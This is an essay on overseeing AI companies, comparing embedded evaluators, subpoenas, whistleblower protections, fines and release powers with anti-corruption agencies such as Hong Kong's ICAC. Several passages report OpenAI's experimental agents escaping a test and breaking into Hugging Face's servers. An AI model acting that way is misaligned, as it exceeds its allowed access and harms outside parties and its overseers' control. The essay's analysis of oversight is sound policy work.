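In September 2026 Amodei promised embedded evaluators "employee-like access" at Anthropic. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

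The terms differ a good deal, even between two evaluators at the same company:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected tests and transcripts |
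| Company's control over publication | No veto, but Anthropic can redact preset categories of information and decides what falls into them | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

METR's first large assessment at Anthropic gives some idea of what deep access can produce. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent more than eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR's only compensation from Anthropic was free use of its models.

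METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty was large, and METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. An outsider could not have made the same estimate from published reports.

The public, however, could not check much of the reasoning and had to trust METR's judgment. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the preset categories it announced in October. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had a legitimate concern that the information could help other developers speed up, and METR was free to state its main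 conclusions and describe what was missing.

OpenAI's programme is further from what its chief executive promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff. OpenAI replied in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance.

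OpenAI has not delivered the employee-like access Altman promised, although a cautious start is reasonable for a company opening its most sensitive systems to outsiders. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but also concludes that OpenAI has not delivered the promised access.

Even "embedded" organisations can do very different jobs. At OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for success, and will set its own priorities within agreed limits. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it is a weak check on whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

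The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction in Transluce's agreement. If Transluce found that OpenAI was using such a model without a promised safeguard, it could not tell the public. The full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This committee is independent of OpenAI's managers, but everyone who could act on the findings would belong to the OpenAI organisation.

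Apollo faces a different obstacle when it talks to OpenAI's staff. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo cannot publish this unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. The rule guards against rumours and honest mistakes. But by asking for confirmation, Apollo reveals to OpenAI what it has heard, and perhaps who said it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the agreement.

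### When the company can withdraw access

Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank examiner has legal authority and cannot be removed by the bank. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and is socially close to the people it checks. METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies.

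METR's work since then suggests that Gyges goes too far in dismissing METR as a check. METR told the public that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold and that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence, which an evaluator that only wanted to please the company would not have done.

But this was a fairly easy test of METR's independence. Amodei had already named AI-driven acceleration as his first concern when he called for a slowdown in September, so the finding supported his argument. METR would find it harder to report, shortly before an important release, that Anthropic had broken a commitment and concealed it. Outsiders don't know how Anthropic would respond, and Anthropic may not know either.

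An evaluator who depends on permission also has trouble investigating quietly. The ICAC can study a suspect's bank account before he knows he is a suspect. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and each request may reveal what Transluce suspects. A company that wanted to hide something would then have time to prepare an explanation or delete a file. The comparison with the ICAC is strong here because it depends only on who learns of the inquiry first. This risk is smaller if evaluators get broad access at the start and can search files without asking.

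Transluce plans to publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Every evaluator should have this safeguard, because it takes little effort and a company will find it harder to refuse a request if the refusal becomes public. The public still cannot tell whether the company was protecting a trade secret or hiding a violation, and finding out requires someone with the power to overrule the company.

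A law requiring companies to host evaluators, as Amodei proposes, would stop a company from ending the arrangement. The company could still withhold an inconvenient file unless the law also specified what evaluators may see and who settles disputes. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can demand

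The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can already overrule a company in some cases. In October 2026 it confirmed subpoenaing Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

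These demands rank highest because the companies cannot simply decline them. They can object or negotiate, but the FTC can ask a court to enforce a valid demand. Executives also take a personal risk if they lie under oath, which they usually don't if they lie in an informal conversation with an embedded evaluator.

The FTC is using its power to examine unfair or deceptive practices, which is narrower than a safety regulator's authority. If a company told customers that it tested every model for a certain danger but skipped the tests, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. It would have a harder case against a company that took a serious risk but had never promised anything about it. Vague commitments therefore protect a company even when the investigator has subpoena power.

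Investigators also have to know what to ask for. A request for "all safety records" could produce millions of files, while a narrow one might miss the relevant training run. Company lawyers will usually review everything before releasing it, and the answers may arrive months after the event. An embedded evaluator can notice a problem as it happens and knows which log would show what went wrong, but cannot force the company to hand it over.

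The ICAC has both kinds of power in one agency, and the Godber case needed both, with records to identify a suspect and testimony to prove a crime. AI oversight could get much the same result by dividing the work between embedded evaluators and an agency with the power to compel answers. If a developer refused an evaluator's request, the evaluator could refer it to the agency, and the developer would know this before refusing.

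## How insiders report, and what protects them

A subpoena is of little use to an investigator who doesn't know that anything has happened. Hong Kong's ICAC usually finds out from a complaint. Excluding those about elections, it received 1,780 complaints in 2025, 14% fewer than the year before (ICAC, 2026). About 70% concerned the private sector, 24% government departments and 6% other public bodies.

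Hong Kong's government departments report few of the corruption complaints about their own staff. According to the ICAC advisory committees' reports for 2025, the agency received 426 complaints about departmental staff, while departments referred 95 cases. Even if every referral concerned a department's own staff, more than three-quarters of the complaints came from someone else. California's SB 53 relies on AI companies to report their own safety incidents. Judging by the Hong Kong figures, an overseer who waited for such reports would probably miss many incidents. The comparison is loose, because a department may not know that its official took a bribe, whereas an AI company usually has records of its own tests.

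### Why people in Hong Kong give their names

In 2025, 71% of people who complained to the ICAC identified themselves, which helps investigators because they can ask follow-up questions. Kwok writes in *Successful Anti-Corruption Strategy & International Good Practices* that most reports were anonymous before the ICAC existed, and that by about 2011 more than 75% came from people who gave their names. He gives no figure for the earlier period, and the share has fallen slightly since 2011, but the change still looks large. Blair-Kerr, who doubted in 1973 that the public would tell a new body more than it told the police, was probably too pessimistic.

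Kwok credits a 24-hour report centre, a well-publicised hotline and a team of investigators on standby for urgent complaints. People can also complain in person at seven regional offices.

The ICAC also keeps its informers' names secret. Under Hong Kong's bribery law, lawyers generally cannot force a witness in court to reveal who informed the ICAC, though a judge can lift this protection if the informer knowingly lied. The ban on revealing an investigation also protects informers, since a suspect who hears of it early may guess who complained. The Standard's *Ex bank staff charged for tipping off relative on ICAC probe* reports that a former bank employee was charged with warning a relative about an ICAC investigation.

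Secrecy would have achieved little if complaints had produced no results. By 1975 Godber was in prison, and the ICAC publicised its successful cases. Kwok thinks an agency has to pursue major targets first, because the public won't support it while powerful offenders remain in place. The ICAC introduced most of these measures at about the same time, so we can't tell from the figures which mattered most.

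Satyendra Dubey, an engineer on India's national highway programme, had much less protection. In November 2002 he wrote to the prime minister about corruption there and asked for his name to stay secret. Officials forwarded the letter, with his personal details, to the ministry responsible for the roads. A year later someone shot him dead in Gaya. Federal investigators concluded that it was a robbery, and a court convicted three men in 2010, so the leak may have had nothing to do with his death. But other engineers could not have known that in 2003, so any with something to report had good reason to keep quiet. In 2004, after a public outcry, the government set up a confidential channel for informants.

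Anonymity would protect AI company staff less well than it protects people who report to anti-corruption agencies. Any of several hundred residents might have complained about a building contract, but a report about a particular training run may narrow the source to a team of ten. Since a company can often guess who reported it, its staff need strong protection against retaliation as well as anonymity.

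### What the law offers AI company staff

Protection for AI company staff depends mostly on where they work. In California, it comes mainly from SB 53. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026.

The United States has no equivalent federal law for private AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, but it was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In August, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) thought the amendment had the best chance of reaching a vote (*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

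| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and some relatives | Employees; the defence bill amendment adds contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a violation of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security |
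| Who may receive the report | California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar safety role with authority to investigate | The company, a national authority or the EU's AI Office; the public in limited circumstances | Congress, the Justice Department or a manager |
| Remedy for retaliation | Damages, court orders and legal fees | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Reinstatement and double back pay |

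California's older whistleblower law also protects employees in any role who report violations of law to the government, including violations of SB 53.

SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. Under the text published by FindLaw, an employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This helps employees because an employer can nearly always offer another reason. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure had nothing to do with her objections.

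The largest developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, withholding a report from any officer or director accused in it.

According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the state can fine retaliation only up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A lawsuit by the employee is probably the bigger deterrent.

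The EU's AI Office has had an online channel for anonymous reports since November 2025. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. EU countries apply the directive through their own employment laws, so an engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office but probably cannot rely on the directive if the company retaliates.

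### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI safety staff is legal. SB 53 goes further by covering catastrophic risks, but only those in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not seem to qualify, whereas New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

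Suppose an engineer had predicted in June 2026 that OpenAI's agents might escape from a test and break into another company's servers, as they later did at Hugging Face. To report the danger itself under SB 53, she would have needed reasonable cause to think the damage could reach the law's threshold. But if OpenAI had failed to apply specific controls that its safety framework promised for such tests, she could have reported that failure as a violation of law. A vague framework therefore leaves staff with less they can safely report and auditors with less to check.

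The federal bill would remove this problem by protecting reports of any substantial and specific danger. Federal whistleblower law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. The article is partly advocacy, since Koch helps AI whistleblowers.

SB 53 also leaves contractors unprotected. AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour, but California's whistleblower law covers only employees. LawAI adds that outside evaluation providers have no protection from retaliation either. That would include the auditors companies are hiring under the White House accord, so a company could drop an auditor for going to the Attorney General.

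A House bill introduced in October might protect some insiders. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) describes protection for people who disclose wrongdoing at current or former workplaces under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction. That could cover an employee who disclosed that a company had lied to customers about its safety tests.

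### Talking to an outside evaluator

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Chan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". Its stated reason was that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, not that they had spoken out about safety. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

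Twenty House Democrats then questioned OpenAI about the dismissals. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the company had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research group Redwood Research. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

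Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treats the firings as evidence that self-policing is dangerous, but a company can have a legitimate reason to punish even a safety researcher for a leak.

The dispute does expose a gap in the law. SB 53 protects reports to government and to certain people inside the company, and the federal bill would do much the same, but neither clearly protects a conversation with METR or Redwood Research. So even if the researchers' account is correct, these laws might not have helped them.

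Embedded evaluators depend on such conversations, and the three researchers said they feared the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to speak freely. If Congress requires companies to host evaluators, it should also name those evaluators as people staff may safely report to. Private evaluators have neither the legal powers nor the duty of secrecy of Hong Kong's anti-corruption agency, which informers can approach directly.

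### Exit agreements and equity

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, which the companies can use to keep people quiet even after they leave. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose vested equity (shares or similar rights they had already earned). In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk.

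After press coverage, OpenAI said it would not take back vested equity. It dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from their promises. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns.

SB 53 now bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, and the EU directive makes such terms unenforceable. But both laws mainly protect reports to the authorities or within the company, so a Californian company can still ask a departing researcher not to criticise it in public.

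Google DeepMind still has a similar clause in older contracts. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, relaying a *Washington Post* report from November 2026, describes a lifelong ban on criticising the company. Google has begun removing the clause from new contracts and says it does not plan to enforce it against people who leave. British law would void it anyway where it blocked a protected whistleblowing report. But few employees know exactly which reports are protected, so the clause can deter them even if no court would uphold it. One employee told the *Post* that in that case its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

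Shares also give an employee more to lose from being fired. If a large block was about to vest, the loss may exceed several years' salary. The federal bill's double back pay would cover that loss only if courts counted the shares as pay, which a law written for AI staff could explicitly require.

### False reports and trade secrets

Making it easier to report has drawbacks. A resentful colleague can invent an accusation, an honest employee can misread a test result, and a report about a model may contain information that a rival would pay for.

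Anti-corruption agencies deal with the first two problems by screening complaints before they act. In 2025, the ICAC considered 1,449 of its 1,780 complaints pursuable. Panels of three outsiders reviewed its decisions on 341 non-pursuable complaints and 1,570 completed minor investigations in only eight sittings. They had about 240 files per sitting, too many to read closely. Prosecutors charged 175 people in 79 cases that year, so most complaints never led to a public accusation. Knowingly making a false report to the ICAC is also a crime.

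Singapore's bureau takes up a smaller share of reports. The Online Citizen's *Singapore corruption cases fall in 2025 as conviction rate rises* (2026) reports that the bureau received 160 corruption reports in 2025, 56 of them anonymous, and registered 68 cases for investigation, 16 of them from anonymous sources. If the cases came from that year's reports, the bureau took up about 29% of the anonymous reports and 50% of the rest. Had it ignored anonymous reports, it would still have missed nearly a quarter of its cases.

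These figures address the worry about false reports fairly well, and they suggest that AI companies have little to fear from an overseer that investigates quietly before accusing anyone.

Trade secrets are a more serious concern, since a leaked training method could be worth far more than most bribes. Sending reports to a public authority with a duty of secrecy would reduce the risk of a leak. Since 2016, US federal law has also protected people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to the government to report a suspected violation of law. That protection does not clearly cover someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

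Screening also takes expertise. An ordinary investigator can judge whether a bribery allegation is plausible, but fewer people can judge whether a gap in a model's monitoring is serious. LawAI says that California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services both need access to specialists for this, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law. An engineer could therefore make a protected report about a real danger that leads to no action.

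## What happens after a violation is found

A finding matters only if somebody acts on it. Some anti-corruption agencies, including Hong Kong's ICAC, investigate a case and then pass it to a separate prosecutor. Indonesia's KPK both investigates and prosecutes. Other agencies cannot arrest or charge anyone and rely on publishing their findings.

### Why the ICAC does not prosecute

In Hong Kong, nobody can stand trial for bribery unless the Secretary for Justice consents. An investigator who has spent two years on a suspect usually believes in the case and wants the work to produce a result. A prosecutor reading the file for the first time is more likely to notice that the main witness is unreliable. Separating investigation from prosecution also limits what a dishonest or politically motivated investigator can do, which matters at an agency that can search homes and detain people.

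But separating investigation from prosecution lets one office hold up every case. Hong Kong's Secretary for Justice belongs to the government and may have to decide whether to charge a colleague. Prosecutors can be corrupt too, as the ICAC found when it arrested the Deputy Director of Public Prosecutions. Outsiders usually can't tell whether prosecutors dropped a weak case or protected a suspect, but publishing the reasons may harm someone who will never get a trial to clear their name.

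An agency that prosecutes its own cases avoids this bottleneck, but it has a reason to pick easy ones. Gabriel Kuris, who compared dozens of anti-corruption agencies in a 2015 article, attributes the KPK's near-perfect conviction record to its focus on simple bribery, which it could prove with phone taps and stings. He says it arguably avoided more complicated, higher-stakes frauds. An AI regulator that wanted a good record in court might likewise pursue developers for late paperwork and avoid disputes over whether a model's safeguards were adequate.

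California has not separated the two roles for AI companies. In August 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and at the end of September he served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company about seven weeks later. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations.

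A court still has to judge these allegations. The combined role is easier to defend here than in a bribery case, because the penalties are civil and nobody faces prison. But an elected attorney general may gain politically from suing a famous company, and no separate prosecutor reviews that decision.

### When agencies that can only publish succeed

Kuris divides agencies into "guard dogs", which have police powers, and "watchdogs", which can typically hold hearings, demand documents and publish reports. He found that independence, political will and reliable partners mattered more to an agency's effectiveness than police powers did.

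One example of a successful watchdog is Slovenia's Commission for the Prevention of Corruption, which had about 30 staff and relied on its power to demand evidence. It first published opinions on supposedly hypothetical cases, which informed readers could match to real officials. After the financial crisis, it issued reports on the country's leaders, and its head called on both the prime minister and the opposition leader to resign. The reports helped start nationwide protests that brought down the government. In Ghana, a human rights commission's public hearings and reports led a minister to resign over corruption for the first time in the country's history.

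A watchdog has some advantages over a stronger agency. It doesn't have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, so it can report conduct that is harmful but legal. It can also explain its findings while they are still in the news. In Mauritius, by contrast, suspects denounced their prosecutions as political while secrecy rules kept the agency from replying. Agencies in Botswana and Lithuania won praise for charging prominent people and then lost credibility when the cases stalled in court or failed on technicalities.

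But watchdogs need someone else to act. Kuris found that they depend on prosecutors and other officials, and that they rely on the press, campaigners and the public even more than guard dogs do. He drew on existing case studies, many of them his own, and did not count how many watchdogs failed, so his evidence shows what such bodies can achieve but not how often they do. Slovenia's reports also came out when voters may already have been angry with their leaders.

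METR and the other private evaluators of AI companies are weaker than Slovenia's commission because they cannot demand evidence. And while Slovenian voters could remove a government, only an AI company's owners or directors can remove its management. Publishing findings still puts some pressure on the company, since customers can leave and an attorney general can sue, but the Slovenian example gives only modest support to relying on publication alone.

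### Public hearings and damaged reputations

Australia's anti-corruption commissions can publish reports, and most can also question witnesses in public. The New South Wales ICAC may hold a public hearing whenever it considers one to be in the public interest. The federal and Victorian commissions may do so only in "exceptional circumstances". South Australia's commission has never had the power to hold public hearings.

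Public hearings are rare even in New South Wales. The chief commissioner of the state's anti-corruption agency, John Hatzistergos, told Ng that the agency receives about 3,500 matters a year and had recently held one or two public inquiries annually. On average, about 4,100 people a day watch the inquiries online. Stephen O'Bryan, the former head of Victoria's anti-corruption commission, said that each of his five series of hearings brought in new information from whistleblowers and the public.

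His successor, Robert Redlich, believes that hearings also make findings harder to ignore. After public hearings in the Operation Watts investigation, Victoria's premier immediately accepted every recommendation. After Operation Daintree, which had no public hearings, the premier said publicly that there were no findings, although the commission had made many adverse ones. Redlich ran the commission, so he is not a neutral source, and he admits that Operation Watts also helped the premier get rid of a minister from a rival faction.

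Public hearings can severely harm witnesses. Kylie Kilgour, a deputy commissioner at the federal commission, recalled that a person had died by suicide after appearing at a public hearing in Victoria, while waiting for the outcome. Public hearings can also delay a later trial, because jurors may already have heard the evidence. Paul Brereton, who headed the federal commission, added that most witnesses speak more freely in private. John Rau, a former attorney-general of South Australia, opposes all public hearings, arguing that a one-line statement clearing somebody years later cannot repair the damage.

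Commissions have found ways to limit this harm. The New South Wales commission generally questions witnesses in private first, and can withhold names or switch off the video. In Western Australia, John McKechnie generally did not question the main suspect in public. Instead, he called department heads who were not suspects and asked how the misconduct had happened under their leadership. Of the 58 people Ng interviewed, 55 supported some power to hold public hearings.

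McKechnie's approach seems the best one for AI regulators to copy. A regulator could question a chief executive in public about why a promised test did not take place, and question the engineers in private. This inference is fairly strong because the case for privacy is weaker for a company than for a person.

### The Carne case

A commission may be unable even to publish a report if the law does not clearly give it that power. In June 2018 Queensland's Crime and Corruption Commission received an anonymous complaint about Peter Carne, the state's Public Trustee. Its investigation report made no finding of corrupt conduct, according to the High Court of Australia's *Crime and Corruption Commission v. Carne*. The commission asked its parliamentary oversight committee to have the report tabled in Parliament, which would have made it public, and Carne went to court to stop this.

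The commission argued that parliamentary privilege protected the report from the courts. The judges disagreed, according to the High Court of Australia's summary of its judgment, *Crime and Corruption Commission v Carne* (2023). They found that the commission had written the report to make it public, not for the committee's business, and that nothing in the commission's governing law authorised it.

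The commission counted 32 earlier investigation reports and 256 other public statements, going back 26 years, that the ruling left without a legal basis. InDaily Queensland's *High Court ruling on Carne helps Trad, throws spanner into CCC reports* (2023) quotes the politician Tim Nicholls complaining that "the antiseptic of sunlight" would no longer reach the executive. Parliament restored the commission's power to report publicly in 2025, after a change of government.

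Carne had a reasonable grievance, since the commission wanted to publish a critical report about him without having found him corrupt. But the ruling also stopped the commission from reporting on cases where it had found corruption. A law for AI oversight should therefore state explicitly that the overseer may publish findings about a named company, including findings that fall short of a violation. The inference is strong because an AI company could challenge an overseer's legal authority just as Carne did.

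### Publishing without the developer's approval

Current law gives the public little of this information. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents, but it must be anonymised and aggregated, so customers could not learn from it which company had an incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The state may pass individual reports to lawmakers and other agencies.

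Embedded evaluators can name the company, but their contracts give it some say over what they publish. A regulator could instead follow the Australian rule for adverse findings. It would show the company a draft, consider its objections, remove genuine trade secrets or security details, and then publish on its own authority. The company could correct mistakes but could not delay the report indefinitely by refusing to agree.

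### Fines

The maximum fines differ enormously:

| Law | Maximum fine | Who can seek or impose it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | The Attorney General, in court |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | The Attorney General, in court |
| EU AI Act | 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission |

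Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) sets a penalty, based on the severity of the violation, for a company that breaks its own safety framework, fails to report an incident or makes a prohibited false statement. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* penalizes similar violations and bars private lawsuits over violations of the act. It also forbids a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, but the fine for not filing is only $1,000 a day.

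Both states had considered much larger fines. The California Legislature (2025) cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million before passing the bill. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York lowered its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million.

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission fine a company for refusing access to a model or supplying misleading information. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must hear the company's side before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase it.

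### When a fine deters

A company that thinks only about money will keep its promise if

probability of detection × fine > gain from the violation.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Fortune*'s *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At this rate, the company takes in the equivalent of SB 53's maximum fine in less than eight minutes.

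Suppose that skipping a promised test lets a company of Anthropic's size release a model a week early. The company gains only the extra revenue from the new model, because its existing models would have kept selling anyway. If the new model raises revenue by 1% that week, the gain is $13 million. A $1 million fine would not deter the company even if the state were certain to catch it. With a 20% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $65 million. A court might count the skipped test, a false statement about it and a faulty report as three violations, but that would raise the maximum fine only to $3 million.

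(Revenue is not profit, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. But a company may value an early release for the customers it wins from rivals as well as for immediate profit.)

The EU's limit comes much closer to what deterrence requires, but it is based on the previous year's revenue, which can be far below a fast-growing company's current revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If every quarter of 2025 had matched that, the maximum fine in 2026 would be about $168 million, enough to deter the violation in the example if the chance of detection were above 8%. A maximum fine based on 2026 revenue could exceed $1 billion.

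Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner took another approach in a bill they introduced in September, which would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). The maximum fine for one violation would reach about $91 million over a year, which could deter a company from leaving a safeguard switched off, but not from skipping a test to release a week early.

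The chance of detection also looks low. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check compliance and relies on press reports, tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. Even OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it. SB 53 may not have required a report, because its definition of a critical incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and very large losses, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

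Fines are not the only cost of getting caught. Customers may leave, and the company may face lawsuits. The condition then becomes

probability of detection × (fine + lost business + legal costs) > gain.

If a violation gains a company $13 million and has a 20% chance of being detected, deterring it takes more than $64 million in other costs on top of a $1 million fine. A company with $1.3 billion in weekly revenue would lose $65 million if its sales fell by 5% for one week, so even a brief loss of customers could deter it far more than SB 53's fine does. But this would happen only if the public learned of the violation and customers cared about it, and some may care more about how good the model is.

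The threat of reputational damage can also backfire, because a company that reports its own violation suffers that damage too. It may prefer to hide the problem and accept a small risk of discovery. A regulator could offset this incentive with far lower fines for companies that report promptly, much as Hong Kong reduces sentences for offenders who confess and testify.

### Personal liability for false statements

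The executive who approves a violation usually doesn't pay the fine, though the deterrence calculation treats the company as one decision-maker. The executive may earn a large bonus for a successful release and leave before the case reaches court. Bribery laws avoid this problem by punishing the individual, as when Godber went to prison.

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbids large developers from misstating how well they follow their own frameworks. It makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. An early version of SB 1047, a previous California bill, would have gone further by requiring a chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury (California Legislature, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom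 vetoed the bill that year.

Executives who must sign a statement will find it harder to say later that they didn't know about a problem, so they have a reason to ask before signing. The heads of American listed companies already certify their financial reports. But no executive can check every test, and frightened executives might have lawyers write statements too vague to be false. Liability should therefore cover only knowingly false statements about specific facts, such as whether a test took place. The comparison with bribery is fairly strong for a deliberate lie, but weak for an honest misjudgment of a model's risks.

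### Power to delay or stop a release

Publication and punishment usually come after the harm, which may be too late for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. All three main bills in Congress would let the government block dangerous models. Anti-corruption agencies are only a partial precedent for this, since they mostly investigate past conduct. Hong Kong's nearest equivalent to blocking a model is a temporary measure, such as a magistrate's order to surrender a passport.

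Under Article 93 of the *EU AI Act*, the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn, but this power may not cover models that a company is still testing. The Hugging Face attack came from experimental models, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers such cases. A power to stop only public releases would not have prevented that attack.

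Enforcement in Europe has begun with regulators questioning AI developers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

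In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a mandatory federal review in which CAISI would test the most capable models before public release and recommend safeguards, but the developer would decide whether to release them. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that this makes the review closer to advice. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response, and it would remain liable for severe harm. Khan thinks this arrangement could work for most risks but not for catastrophes, because neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo them.

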